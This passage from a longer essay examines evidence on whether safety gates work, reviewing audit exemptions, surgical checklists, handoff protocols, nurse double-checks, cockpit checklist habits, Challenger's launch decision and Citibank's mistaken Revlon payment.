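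SEC staff concluded in 2011 that they had no specific evidence to justify exempting mid-size companies from auditor testing, according to Insurance Journal's *SEC* (2011). In May 2026 the commission proposed a far larger exemption. Mondaq's *SEC’s Filer Status Proposal* reports that about 81 per cent of companies would be exempt, though they account for only 6.5 per cent of the value of publicly held shares. Managers would still have to assess their own controls. The law professor Georgiev (2026) objects that the proposal would turn a temporary concession for young companies into the norm.

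The people who ask for evidence often don't pay for it. Cunningham (2025) told Congress that active investors often find the disclosures redundant, while passive investors, who hold shares without studying each company, rely on them as a safeguard for the whole market. Each company pays for its own disclosures. Accounting firms have a more direct interest. Umesh (2026) reports in *SEC audit rule rollback puts $400m in accounting fees at risk* that they are trying to protect more than $400 million a year in fees that they could lose because of the exemption. The tests may still be useful, but the firms' interest is a reason to discount what they say about the benefits.

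### Controls adopted for show

The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan offered a less flattering explanation for such records in their 1977 paper *Institutionalized Organizations*. They argued that organisations adopt formal structures because society regards them as the mark of a properly run organisation. These structures bring organisations support and help them survive, even if they do nothing for the work. Following every rule literally would often get in the way, so organisations let daily work differ from the official procedure and avoid inspections that would reveal the difference. A favourite example was American schools, which took great care over teachers' certificates and pupils' grades but rarely inspected what happened in the classroom.

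*The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983), by Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell, gives three reasons why organisations in the same field come to look alike. Sometimes a government or a large customer forces them to. Managers who are unsure what works copy organisations that seem successful. Professionals carry the same habits from one employer to the next. How a control spread doesn't show whether it works. The Pentagon's quality specification, the ancestor of ISO 9000, spread partly because customers demanded it, but a supplier who adopted it under pressure may still have ended up with a useful procedure.

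Michael Power, a British accounting professor, was similarly suspicious of auditing. In *The Audit Society* (1997) he argued that auditors had shifted from examining the work to examining the systems that organisations use to control it. Organisations respond by producing whatever an auditor can check. The public is reassured but may know no more than before about the quality of the teaching or medical care. Power's argument gets some support from the profession's own standards, as reprinted by GAO, under which auditors should evaluate a company's internal controls and use the result to decide how much testing to do.

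Power's description also fits sterile drugs, but it is not much of a criticism there, because an inspector who wants to know whether a batch is safe learns more from the steriliser's validation than from testing 20 more bottles. Auditing the system becomes a ritual when someone could examine the work directly at reasonable cost and nobody does, as with McKesson's warehouses.

### Telling function from ceremony

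If organisations adopt a control because they need it, those that face the hazard should adopt it first. Pamela Tolbert and Lynne Zucker tested a version of this idea in 1983, using the civil service rules that American cities adopted between 1880 and 1935. Where states did not require the rules, a city's own characteristics predicted early adoption but not late adoption. Tolbert and Zucker concluded that the late adopters were conforming to what a city government was by then supposed to look like. But the late adopters could also have learned from the early ones that the rules worked, which would produce much the same pattern.

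Changes after adoption are better evidence of whether a control works. An effective control should reduce defects, injuries or losses, and people should use its records between audits. If the control is mainly ceremonial, sales or reputation may improve while the work stays the same, and staff will fill in forms shortly before the auditor arrives. The best test would assign the control at random, but nobody has done this with a national quality standard.

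Researchers have followed companies that chose to adopt ISO 9001. Charles Corbett, María Montes-Sancho and David Kirsch (2005) found that American manufacturers' financial performance improved after certification relative to similar companies, although the size of the improvement depended on the comparison group. David Levine and Michael Toffel (2010) compared adopters with similar non-adopters in a matched sample of nearly 1,000 California companies. Adopters were much more likely to survive, and their sales, employment and wages grew faster. Their injury rates fell slightly, but the total cost of injuries did not.

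These results count against the idea that certification is an empty expense, but they do not show that it improves products. Well-run companies may be more likely to seek certificates, and customers may prefer certified suppliers. Ann Terlaak and Andrew King (2006) studied the second possibility in American factories. Certified factories grew faster, and improvements in their operations did not explain the growth. The effect was larger where buyers had more trouble learning about suppliers. The certificate seems to have been valuable mainly as evidence for outsiders, which fits the third proposed reason for gates quite well. However, buyers would respond the same way to a certificate that only looked like evidence of quality.

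Petra Christmann and Glen Taylor (2006) surveyed certified companies in China and found that companies with the same certificate could differ greatly in how much effort they put into meeting the standard. Companies followed the standard more thoroughly in their daily work when their customers monitored them and were likely to penalise them for not complying.

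## Do checklists and handoff protocols reduce harm when tested?

Hospitals have tested checklists far more thoroughly than anyone has tested quality certificates. Surgical complications are common enough for researchers to count within months, and researchers can compare the same operating rooms before and after a checklist is introduced. The results still conflict, and the best-known disagreement is over a single surgical checklist.

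### The surgical checklist in eight cities

The World Health Organization (WHO) introduced its Surgical Safety Checklist in 2008. Staff pause at three transitions to go through its 19 items. Before anaesthesia, they confirm aloud who the patient is, where on the body the surgeon will operate and whether the patient has any allergies. Before the first cut, everyone in the room gives their name and role, and the team discuss what might go wrong and confirm that the patient has had any necessary antibiotics within the past hour. Before the patient leaves the operating room, a nurse confirms that the count of needles, sponges and instruments is complete.

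Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, followed 3,733 patients at eight hospitals, from Seattle to rural Tanzania, then introduced the checklist and followed 3,955 more. Complications in hospital fell from 11.0 to 7.0 per cent of patients, and deaths from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent. Neither fall is likely to be due to chance, though the death rates correspond to only about 56 deaths before the checklist and 32 after.

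The study had no control group, but the researchers argued that a general trend could hardly have produced such a large fall in less than a year. They also found that the mix of patients had barely changed and that having a data collector in the room made no difference to the result.

At one hospital, complications fell from 21.4 to 5.5 per cent, mainly because wound infections fell from 20.5 to 3.6 per cent. Staff there had started giving antibiotics correctly to 96 per cent of patients instead of 30 per cent, so the checklist seems to have worked by getting them to take a step they had often missed. Excluding that hospital, the overall complication rate fell from about 10 to 7 per cent.

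At another hospital, staff performed all six tracked safety steps for 94 per cent of patients both before and after adopting the checklist, yet complications fell from 11.6 to 7.0 per cent. The team introductions and briefings may have helped, or staff may have taken more care because they knew they were being studied (the Hawthorne effect). A before-and-after study can't separate these explanations.

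### Ontario makes the checklist compulsory

Within a few years, almost 6,000 hospitals were using the checklist or had expressed interest in it. From July 2010, Ontario's health ministry required hospitals to report publicly how often they used one. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) used this to study 101 hospitals, comparing 109,341 operations in a three-month period before each hospital adopted a checklist with 106,370 in a similar period afterwards.

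After adjustment for differences between patients, deaths fell from 0.71 to 0.65 per cent and complications from 3.86 to 3.82 per cent. Neither change was statistically significant. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the change in the odds of death ran from a 20 per cent reduction to a 3 per cent increase. Ontario's figures are hard to reconcile with anything like the halving of deaths in the eight-city study, though they don't show that the checklist was useless.

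Hospitals reported using the checklist in at least 98 per cent of operations after June 2010. Lucian Leape, a patient-safety researcher at Harvard, doubted such figures in an editorial covered by The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*. In a commentary published by Longwoods, people who had helped introduce the checklist across Canada also objected to the study's methods and conclusions. They had a stake in the outcome, but poor completion is a serious possibility, which Urbach and colleagues also raised, citing a Dutch hospital where staff fully completed the checklist in only 39 per cent of operations after it became compulsory.

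After that Dutch hospital introduced the checklist, patients had much lower odds of dying if staff had completed it, and higher odds if staff had skipped it. This is not strong evidence that the checklist saved lives, because comparing completed with skipped checklists partly compares planned operations with emergencies. A surgeon with a bleeding patient may have no time for the checklist, and that patient is more likely to die anyway. *Compliance and completeness of WHO Surgical Safety Checklist*, an audit of a neurosurgery centre in Nepal, found that staff had not filled in the checklist for 38 per cent of emergency operations.

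If Ontario's staff ticked boxes without pausing to talk, the study is weak evidence of whether pausing helps. It is still good evidence of the effect of requiring a checklist and collecting compliance figures, which is what a ministry can order.

### Studies with a comparison group

Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues (2015), in *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes*, ran a stepped-wedge trial in two Norwegian hospitals. After three months in which none used the checklist, five surgical specialties adopted it one at a time, in random order, three to four weeks apart. The staggered start meant that some specialties were using the checklist while others were not, which helps separate its effect from that of a trend affecting them all.

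Complications fell from 19.9 per cent of 2,212 operations without the checklist to 11.5 per cent of 2,263 with it. The second figure leaves out 820 operations in which staff should have used the whole checklist but used only part of it or none. A fair test of introducing a checklist has to include them, and the rate is then 12.4 per cent, which is still a large fall. The rate in those 820 operations alone works out at about 15 per cent, also well below the rate before the checklist. Partial use may have helped, but something else had probably improved or the patients had changed. Orthopaedic operations, for example, rose from 33 to 55 per cent of the total.

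After adjustment for specialty, urgency and time, the odds of a complication were still almost twice as high without the checklist. But five specialties are very few to put in random order, and the analysis did not account for patients in the same specialty tending to have similar results, so the published intervals understate the uncertainty. Deaths fell from 1.6 to 1.0 per cent, almost entirely at the smaller hospital, but this could be due to chance.

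Chaudhary and colleagues (2015) randomly assigned 700 patients having abdominal surgery in Chandigarh, India, to operations with or without a modified WHO checklist. In the checklist group, 5.7 per cent died, compared with 10 per cent in the other group. The same hospital treated both groups, so staff may have carried habits from the checklist into the other operations, which would make the checklist look less effective than it was. Staff also knew which patients were in which group, which could have made it look more effective.

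The Dutch SURPASS system uses checklists throughout a patient's hospital stay, with checks at each handoff between ward, operating room and recovery. De Vries and colleagues (2010) introduced it in six hospitals and used five others for comparison. The share of patients with a complication fell from 15.4 to 10.6 per cent and deaths fell from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent, while neither changed much in the comparison hospitals. The hospitals were not randomly assigned, but a national trend should have affected both groups.

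Every hospital in South Carolina could join a twelve-step programme to introduce the WHO checklist, and fourteen had completed it by the end of 2013. *Mortality Trends After a Voluntary Checklist-based Surgical Safety Collaborative* (2017) compares them with the state's other 44 hospitals. Between 2010 and 2013, deaths within 30 days fell from 3.38 to 2.84 per cent in the hospitals that completed the programme and went from 3.50 to 3.71 per cent in the others. The study estimates the difference between the groups at 22 per cent. The comparison is more convincing because the two groups' death rates had followed similar trends before the programme. However, hospitals that complete a voluntary twelve-step programme probably have managers who are improving other things too.

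Scotland introduced the checklist nationally as part of a wider patient-safety programme. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes*, a systematic review, reports that Ramsay and colleagues (2019) studied hospital admissions from 2000 to 2014 and linked the checklist to a 36.6 per cent relative reduction in deaths. Mortality fell by 0.003 percentage points a year before the checklist was introduced, by 0.069 while hospitals were adopting it and by 0.019 afterwards. Patients who did not have surgery showed no such improvement, so the cause was probably specific to surgery. It could have been the checklist or the programme's other changes to surgical care.

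Smaller studies are less consistent. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies, includes a British study of 965 orthopaedic patients in which complications fell from 8.5 to 7.6 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In an American hospital, infections after bowel surgery fell from 24.1 to 11.5 per cent, but infections across all types of surgery hardly changed. A researcher who examines seven specialties has a good chance of finding an improvement in at least one even if the checklist does nothing. *Modifiable Perioperative Practices for the Prevention of Postoperative Complications After Cardiac Surgery*, a recent narrative review of heart surgery, credits checklists with fewer complications and deaths across many specialties, but it adds no new patient data.

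### Michigan and the attempt to match it

A central venous catheter is a tube that doctors place in a large vein to deliver drugs and fluids, and bacteria can travel along it into the blood. In 2004 intensive-care units in Michigan began promoting five practices: washing hands, covering the patient with a full sterile drape, cleaning the skin with chlorhexidine, avoiding the groin where possible and removing catheters patients no longer needed. A checklist covered the insertion, and staff would stop a doctor who skipped a step except in an emergency, which made the checklist a blocking gate.

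*Trends in the epidemiology of catheter-related bloodstream infections*, a Spanish study, reports that the programme covered 103 units in 67 hospitals and that infections fell by 66 per cent. According to the abstract quoted in The Incidental Economist's *Why didn't checklists make surgery safer in Ontario?*, the average rate fell from 7.7 to 1.4 infections per 1,000 catheter-days (one catheter-day is one patient with a catheter for one day) within 18 months. The common claim that infections fell to zero refers to the median, so at least half the units had none, but others still had some.

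The Michigan study had no control group, and catheter infections were falling across the United States anyway. The CDC estimated that intensive-care units had about 43,000 in 2001 and 18,000 in 2009, a fall of 58 per cent. But part of that fall came from programmes like Michigan's, and Michigan improved much faster than the country as a whole. A randomised trial by Marsteller and colleagues (2012) in 45 units found that infections fell from 4.48 to 1.33 per 1,000 catheter-days in units that started a similar programme, and from 2.71 to 2.16 in units waiting to start. This supports the programme, although the first group began with a much higher rate and so had more room to improve.

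From 2009 to 2011, England tried to repeat Michigan's success in a programme called Matching Michigan. *Bloodstream Infections in Critical Care Units in England* reports a 60 per cent fall in infections in adult units, though units varied greatly in how they detected and reported them. By itself, this result looks like a successful replication.

But the English units joined in four groups at different times. If the training had caused the improvement, each group's infection rate should have started falling faster after its own training. Bion and colleagues (2013), who evaluated the programme, found no such acceleration. Infections that patients had caught before reaching intensive care, which the programme did not address, fell in parallel. They concluded that the improvement was probably part of a wider decline in hospital infections. In 2004 the government had set a target to halve bloodstream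 infections with MRSA, a bacterium that resists many antibiotics, and English hospitals had met it by 2008.

*Explaining Matching Michigan*, an observational study of units at work, helps explain why the training added so little. In every unit observed, including two outside the programme, staff already knew the recommended practices and used them widely. In 11 of the 17 participating units, the main or only response to the programme was to set up a system for counting infections. Even if clean insertion prevents infection, a programme to introduce it can't achieve much where staff already do it.

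Extra checks may help more where infections are still common. *Effectiveness of enhanced check during acute phase* describes six intensive-care units that had nurses check how doctors inserted catheters and doctors check how nurses maintained them. Infections fell from 10.24 to 6.33 per 1,000 catheter-days. The starting rate was almost three times England's. Like Michigan's study, though, this one was weakened by having no separate control units.

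### What I-PASS adds to a handoff

Hospital doctors hand over their patients at the end of a shift, much as the day crew did on Piper Alpha. *Secondary analysis of hand-offs in internal medicine using the I-PASS mnemonic* notes that the night doctor looks after more patients, knows few of them and has less help from senior colleagues. I-PASS sets the order in which the two doctors share information, with one element for each letter. Suppose the patient is a six-year-old girl with asthma.

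- Illness severity: the outgoing doctor says that she is stable but needs watching, so the night doctor knows to see her early.
- Patient summary: the outgoing doctor explains what brought her in, what has happened since, how she is now and what the plan is.
- Action list: the night doctor must check her oxygen level at ten and midnight.
- Situational awareness and contingency planning: she may tire during the night, and if her oxygen drops below a stated level, the night doctor should call intensive care.
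- Synthesis by receiver: the night doctor repeats the main points and asks questions.

The last element lets the outgoing doctor notice a misunderstanding while both doctors are still in the room. It doesn't reveal anything the outgoing doctor left out, unless a question happens to bring it out. The night crew on Piper Alpha could have repeated everything they were told without learning about the missing safety valve. The fixed headings help prevent omissions, because a doctor who says nothing about what might go wrong has visibly skipped a heading.

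*Addition of CORES to the I-PASS Handoff* describes a 2014 study in which Amy Starmer and colleagues tested I-PASS in nine American and Canadian training programmes for doctors. The study covered 10,740 admissions of children, half before the programmes adopted I-PASS and half after. Medical errors fell by 23 per cent, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions, and preventable harm to patients fell by 30 per cent, from 4.7 to 3.3. Unpreventable harm stayed at about three per 100, as one would expect if doctors were communicating better and the patients were equally ill. Handoffs took no longer than before.

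This is strong evidence for a before-and-after study, but three of the nine hospitals had no significant fall in errors. The doctors also got workshops, coaching from senior staff and feedback on their handoffs, so the study tested all of these measures together. *I-PASS-Based Handoff Pilot in a High-Volume Urban Hospital* adds that nobody has established how well I-PASS lasts among more experienced doctors.

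Better handoffs don't always lead to measurably healthier patients. Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues (2022), in *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention*, analysed 705 electronic handoffs and found that eight of nine handoff elements were still better after 18 months. Readmissions and urinary infections did not change significantly. Adverse events fell by nearly 25 per cent with an earlier orthopaedic tool, described in *OrthoPass*, but the study had only 127 patients, so this could easily have been chance. A study needs thousands of patients to detect a modest fall in uncommon events, so these results are weak evidence for or against handoff tools reducing harm.

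### Emergencies in a simulator

A surgical team may go years without treating a patient whose heart stops on the operating table, so Arriaga and colleagues (2013) tested crisis checklists in simulations. Seventeen operating-room teams from three hospitals worked through 106 simulated crises, including severe bleeding, cardiac arrest and allergic shock. Each team had written checklists for a randomly chosen half of its crises and worked from memory in the rest.

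In simulated crises, teams missed 6 per cent of the critical steps with a checklist and 23 per cent without one. Every team worked both with and without the checklist, so differences in skill between teams can't explain the gap. Nearly all the participants said they would want the checklist used if they were the patient. A simulation can't measure the effect on real patients' survival. The teams also knew that a crisis was coming and had a checklist for it within reach, whereas a real team must first recognise the emergency and then remember that a checklist exists.

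### Two nurses and one dose

Many hospitals require a second nurse to check certain medicines before a patient gets them. Alsulami and colleagues (2014) watched nurses in a British children's hospital prepare and give 2,000 doses. The nurses were supposed to check each other at up to 15 steps, but a second nurse independently recalculated the dose only 30 per cent of the time. The observers still found errors in 9.6 per cent of doses.

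Johanna Westbrook and colleagues (2021) observed 5,140 doses in an Australian children's hospital and compared each with the patient's records. Reviewers identified errors without knowing which doses had been double-checked. Hospital policy required a double-check for 3,563 of the doses, and nurses double-checked more than 93 per cent of those. But only 36 of these checks were independent. In nearly all the others, the first nurse had told the second something that could influence the answer, such as the expected dose.

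Where double-checking was compulsory, it had no significant link with errors. So few doses went unchecked that the data are consistent with anything from a 35 per cent reduction in the odds of an error to a 21 per cent increase. Where checking was optional, doses that nurses chose to double-check had 29 per cent lower odds of an error. Those nurses may have been more careful in general, or they may have double-checked the doses that worried them, in which case the true benefit is larger. Double-checks took 6.4 minutes on average.

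The study can't establish how well independent checks work, because it included hardly any. A simulation by Douglass and colleagues (2018) had more hopeful results. They planted two errors and randomly assigned nurses to check alone or in pairs. Only a third of the pairs caught a dose that was wrong for the patient's weight, but just 9 per cent of nurses working alone did. All the pairs noticed a wrong vial, compared with 54 per cent of those working alone. The size of the benefit is very uncertain because only 43 pairs of nurses took part.

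### Why the results differ

The table compares deaths in four of the surgical studies. An obvious explanation for Ontario's disappointing result is that few patients there were in danger, since 61 per cent went home the same day.

| Patients | Deaths per 1,000 before | Deaths per 1,000 after | Change | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight-city study, four lower-income hospitals | 21 | 10 | −52% | Yes |
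| Eight-city study, four high-income hospitals | 9 | 6 | −33% | No |
| Norway, full checklist only | 16 | 10 | −38% | No |
| Ontario, all patients | 7.1 | 6.5 | −8% | No |
| Ontario, patients who stayed in hospital | 17.1 | 15.8 | −8% | No |
| South Carolina, 14 hospitals that finished the programme | 33.8 | 28.4 | −16% | Yes |
| South Carolina, 44 other hospitals | 35.0 | 37.1 | +6% | No |

The low death rate can't be the whole explanation. Ontario's inpatients died slightly more often than the patients in the eight-city study did before the checklist, yet their deaths fell by only 8 per cent. The benefit probably depends more on how often staff had been leaving out useful steps. Hospitals in the eight-city study that rarely gave antibiotics on time could easily improve, while the English intensive-care units had already made their easy improvements.

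Incomplete use could explain much of the rest. Suppose a checklist reduces deaths by 40 per cent when a team uses it properly and has no effect otherwise. If teams use it properly in 39 per cent of operations, as in the Dutch hospital, deaths fall by about 16 per cent overall, which is within the margin of error of the Ontario study. The two famous studies may therefore conflict much less than their conclusions suggest.

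Staff also need to learn how to use a checklist. Hospitals in the South Carolina programme adapted the list to local conditions, tried it on a small scale and had people observe and coach the teams, according to *South Carolina hospitals see major drop in post-surgical deaths*, published by Harvard, where the checklist's developers worked. American veterans' hospitals trained surgical teams to hold briefings guided by checklists. Neily and colleagues (2010) found that deaths fell by 18 per cent in 74 trained hospitals and by 7 per cent in 34 that were still waiting for training. Ontario did not require formal team training, but 97 of its 101 hospitals reported using an educational programme or some other special effort. The quality of the training may therefore explain the difference in results, but none of these studies measured it well. They also can't show what the training would have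 achieved without a checklist.

If harm was already falling, a before-and-after study makes the intervention look more effective than it was. The English infection programme is the clearest case. This bias doesn't explain the Ontario result, because surgical results usually improve over time, which would have made the checklist look more effective.

Selective publication may add to the exaggeration. Of 101 hospitals in Ontario, six had significantly fewer complications after adopting the checklist and three had significantly more. By chance alone, about five would show a significant change in one direction or the other. If only the six that improved had published their results, readers would have seen six successes and no failures.

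On this evidence, surgical checklists probably have a moderate benefit where staff used to miss important steps and now carry them out. The evidence for I-PASS is somewhat stronger, because preventable harm fell while other harm did not. The evidence for compulsory double-checking by nurses, as hospitals usually practise it, is weak.

### Why aviation has so few trials

Aviation inspired many of these medical checklists but has almost no comparable trials, mainly because airliners rarely crash. Suppose one flight in a million ends in a fatal accident, which is worse than the recent record, and a new checklist would halve that rate. A trial with a four-in-five chance of detecting the improvement would need about 47 million flights with the checklist and 47 million without. Together, that is more than two years of flying by all the world's airlines. Researchers would need only about 3,100 patients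 in each group to detect a halving of the death rate in the eight-city study.

Even that understates the difficulty, because a checklist can prevent only some kinds of crash. An airline also couldn't run the group without a checklist, because regulators require one and few passengers would volunteer. Researchers can still compare two versions of a checklist in a simulator, as the NTSB asked after the Detroit crash, and count the items that crews miss. On real flights, airlines could count warnings about wrongly set flaps, which are much more common than crashes. A checklist that reduced those warnings would probably prevent some accidents too, but confirming that would take many years of flying.

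## How can a gate be followed and still fail?

Airliner crashes are too rare for a trial to measure whether checklists prevent them, but researchers can sit behind pilots and watch how they use checklists. Degani and Wiener observed 42 crews on 72 flights at one American airline, without telling the crews what the study was about. The pilots called out their checklists, but sometimes did so without checking anything.

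### Reciting the list

At night, some pilots took out the checklist card, left the light off and went through the items from memory. Others touched the card but left it in its slot. In some cockpits the pilot reading the items never looked up to check the answers, and often the other pilot answered immediately without looking either. That removed both safeguards in the challenge-response method. Some pilots called out several items at once and got all the answers back together. When a list was long, pilots tended to set the switches as they read them out, instead of using the list to check switches they had already set.

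Almost all of the 15 airline pilots the researchers interviewed agreed that a checklist often turns into an automatic routine, which some called "sing-song". Investigators of the Delta crash at Dallas timed one such response from the cockpit recording. The first officer answered "fifteen fifteen green light" less than a second after hearing "flaps", which left him hardly any time to look at the lever, dial and light that the correct answer depended on.

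Pilots can easily get into the habit of answering checklist items without looking, because they have nearly always set up the aircraft correctly before they start the list. Their answers are therefore nearly always right, and nothing discourages the habit. Someone who approves an AI agent's actions one after another could slip into the same habit.

Dismukes and Berman (2010), in *Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit*, counted the shortcuts, which Degani and Wiener had not done. Berman, an airline pilot, watched 60 flights at three airlines and recorded 899 departures from procedure, 194 of them in the use of checklists. Someone corrected only 18 per cent of the 899. Pilots left out a required verification 113 times, and somebody caught the omission once. Monitoring captains caught 28 per cent of the flying pilot's deviations, while first officers in the same role caught 12 per cent. First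 officers may have noticed fewer deviations, or noticed them and kept quiet.

These figures sound worse than they are. One airline's checklists had 197 items, and pilots can get each one wrong in several ways, so the researchers estimate that deviations occurred in well under 1 per cent of opportunities. On the 31 flights they examined for consequences, 89 per cent of deviations had no visible effect. Berman worked alone and judged where pilots were looking from the direction of their heads. But the crews knew he was there, so they may have been more careful than usual.

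The rare exceptions can be deadly. In August 2005 a Helios Airways Boeing 737 left Cyprus with its pressurisation switch in the wrong position. The pilots missed it during their preparations and on two checklists, then lost consciousness as the air thinned. All 121 people aboard died.

Degani and Wiener mainly recommended that pilots state what they see. "Altimeters 30.10" takes no longer to say than "checked", and a pilot can't easily say it without looking. This should work best for readings that change from flight to flight. The Delta first officer did state a value, but it was the one he usually gave. Marking off each item also seems to help. Degani and Wiener cite a study of nuclear plants that estimated the chance of an error per item at 1% without check-off and 0.3% with it, though the figures may not carry over to aviation.

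Another option is to split up vague items. On one airline's checklist in the later study, the reply "Checked" to the item "Pressurization" was supposed to cover four switches and two indicators. The airline rewrote the item to name the main switches. Dismukes and Berman thought the new wording still left some out, but a separate line for each would make the list longer and increase the risk of missing one. They also recommend a slower pace, with pilots pointing at each item. They add that few studies have tested the assumptions behind existing checklists, so most of this advice is sensible but unproven.

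### Challenger and the moving standard

Before the space shuttle Challenger's last launch, people examined the evidence closely and argued about it for more than two hours. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints in the shuttle's booster rockets. On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised NASA not to launch if the joints were colder than 53°F, the lowest temperature on any earlier flight. The forecast for the next morning was below freezing.

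NASA managers disputed the data, and Thiokol asked for five minutes to discuss it privately. According to testimony before the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, they talked for about half an hour. Thiokol's managers then overruled their engineers, called the temperature data inconclusive and recommended a launch. Allan McDonald, the company's senior representative at the launch site, refused to sign the recommendation, so a vice president signed it and faxed it over, which gave NASA its sign-off. The next morning hot gas burned through a joint, and all seven astronauts died.

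The data looked less conclusive that night than they were, because the engineers' charts concentrated on flights with damaged O-rings. The commission later counted the undamaged flights as well, and found heat damage to the O-rings on three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above and on all four at 63°F or below. If temperature made no difference, all four of the coldest flights would be among the seven damaged ones only about once in 300 times.

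There had also been an earlier gate, a launch constraint on the booster joints that NASA recorded in July 1985. It was supposed to stop the shuttle flying until someone had dealt with the problem. The record examined at the Presidential Commission's hearings lists the constraint against six flights. The manager in charge of the boosters waived it for every one of them, which made it advisory in practice. The record shows the constraint as closed on 18 December, six weeks before the disaster.

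The Presidential Commission concluded that NASA and Thiokol had failed to recognise the fault in the joint, then failed to fix it and finally treated it as an acceptable risk. The sociologist Diane Vaughan tried to explain how conscientious people could do this. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) she called the process the normalisation of deviance, and on her account it did not require anyone to break a rule. The original design allowed for no erosion of the O-rings. When engineers found some, they analysed it, concluded that there was still a safety margin and approved the next flight. After the shuttle returned, they compared new damage with the damage they had already accepted instead of with the original design. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* describes the same sequence, in which repeated fixes seemed to work because the shuttle kept returning.

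There are good objections to Vaughan's theory. People can follow every rule of a review and still use it as cover, and she accepted that normalised deviance might assist misconduct in other organisations. The deviance also wasn't normal to everyone. Roger Boisjoly, one of the Thiokol engineers, had warned his managers in July 1985 that people could die if the joint failed. The commission thought that Thiokol's managers changed their minds to accommodate a major customer. Vaughan answered some of these points by arguing that the engineers who objected in January had accepted the risk on earlier flights. Her theory explains those earlier approvals well, but it is less convincing about the last half hour, when ordinary commercial pressure seems a sufficient explanation.

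The two explanations suggest different remedies. If standards drift, the people running a review should write down in advance what result would stop the work, and compare each new result with the original design. If managers give way to pressure, dissenting engineers need a route to whoever makes the final decision. The Presidential Commission found that those who decided to launch did not know about Thiokol's first recommendation or its engineers' continuing opposition. A third remedy is to require engineers to prove that a launch is safe. Boisjoly testified that reviews normally required this, but that this time the engineers had to prove the launch unsafe.

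NASA reorganised its safety staff after Challenger, but it lost Columbia in 2003 after years of accepting that foam broke off and hit the shuttle. It then gave engineers more independence from the managers responsible for schedules. The shuttle flew 22 more times without a loss, but this is weak evidence that the change made flights safer, because at the earlier rate of two losses in 113 flights, the chance of 22 safe flights in a row was already about two in three.

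Airlines offer better evidence on limits written in advance. They require pilots to abandon a landing if the aircraft is not stabilised (at the right speed, on the right path and ready to land) by a set height, usually 500 or 1,000 feet. On the flights Dismukes and Berman studied, nine aircraft reached that height unstabilised. One crew abandoned the landing and eight continued. All eight got the aircraft under control before touchdown, but one did so only at 200 feet and landed too far down the runway. Each success presumably made the limit seem a little more negotiable. Dismukes and Berman recommend that airlines either enforce such a limit without exception or change it to one they are willing to enforce.

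### Three approvals and one misunderstanding

In August 2020 Citibank meant to send Revlon's lenders about $7.8 million in interest on a loan it administered for the cosmetics company. It also sent them the entire outstanding principal, for a total of nearly $900 million, using its own money. Three people had approved the payment, as the bank's procedure required.

The trial judge, Jesse Furman, described how this happened. In the bank's loan software, the easiest way to pay the interest was to enter the transaction as though Revlon were repaying the entire loan, and divert the principal to an internal account. Staff had to enter that account in three fields, labelled "principal", "front" and "fund". A contractor in India filled in only the first. A second contractor checked the entry, and a Citibank manager in Delaware gave final approval, saying that the principal was going to the internal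 account. All three people believed that filling in the "principal" field was enough.

The software displayed a warning that money would leave the bank, but the warning didn't give the amount. The staff expected some money to leave because they were paying interest, so the warning gave them no reason to stop. The bank noticed the mistake the next day.

Some lenders returned the money, but ten asset managers kept about $500 million. Claims Journal's *Citigroup Wins Appeal Over Mistaken $500 Million Revlon Wire Transfer* (2022) reports their argument that they had no reason to think a sophisticated bank would err so badly. In effect, they used the bank's reputation for careful controls as a reason to keep its money. Furman ruled for the lenders in February 2021. Three appeal judges unanimously overturned his ruling in September 2022, mainly because the debt was not due for another three years.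 The Second Circuit's *Citibank v. Brigade* (2022) attributes the payment to a "ministerial error" in using a computer program. The bank reached an agreement with all ten managers in December 2022, according to Insurance Journal's *Citi, Revlon Lenders Reach Deal Over $500M Accidental Payment* (2022).

A second checker catches fewer errors if they sometimes trust the first instead of checking. Suppose each checker misses 10 per cent of errors. If the two work independently, both miss the same error only 1 per cent of the time, and this favourable arithmetic is why people add approvers. But if the second checker trusts the first half the time, 5.5 per cent of errors escape. Of every 100 errors, ten get past the first checker. The second approves five of those without examining them and misses a tenth of the other five.

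Citibank's problem was different, because three people can misread the same fields without being lazy or trusting. The last column of the table is based on the assumption that half of each checker's misses come from a misunderstanding they all share.

| Number of checkers | Errors that escape if checkers are independent | If each later checker trusts the others half the time | If half of each checker's misses come from a shared misunderstanding |
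|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.5% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 3.0% | 5.0% |
| 6 | 0.0001% | 0.5% | 5.0% |

With two checkers, misplaced trust and a shared misunderstanding lead to about the same number of errors, so a manager could not tell from the error rate which was the cause. Adding checkers gradually makes up for misplaced trust but does not correct a shared misunderstanding, so a fourth approver with the same training would very likely have approved the Revlon payment too.

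Extra checks can also change how people behave. The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that people who believe they have a backup may take more risk. On Challenger, for example, each joint had a second O-ring behind the first, and Thiokol's revised recommendation said that the second would seal if the first did not. But the second ring was as cold as the first, and NASA had decided in 1982 that it could not rely on the second ring because the joint could bend open under pressure.

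In the payment example, adding a checker who trusts a colleague half the time cuts escaped errors from 10 to 5.5 per cent. If the person entering payments relaxes and makes 1.8 times as many mistakes, the benefit disappears. Sagan relied on cases and did not measure how often this happens. The extra mistakes probably seldom cancel the whole benefit. Most studies find that seat belts save lives, for example, although economists have argued since the 1970s that they encourage faster driving.

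The remedy for misplaced trust is to have the second person work out the answer before seeing the first person's. Nurses in the hospital studies hardly ever did this. Catching a shared misunderstanding requires a check based on different information. Someone at Citibank who knew nothing about the three fields, but saw that the bank was about to send $900 million instead of $8 million, would probably have stopped the payment.

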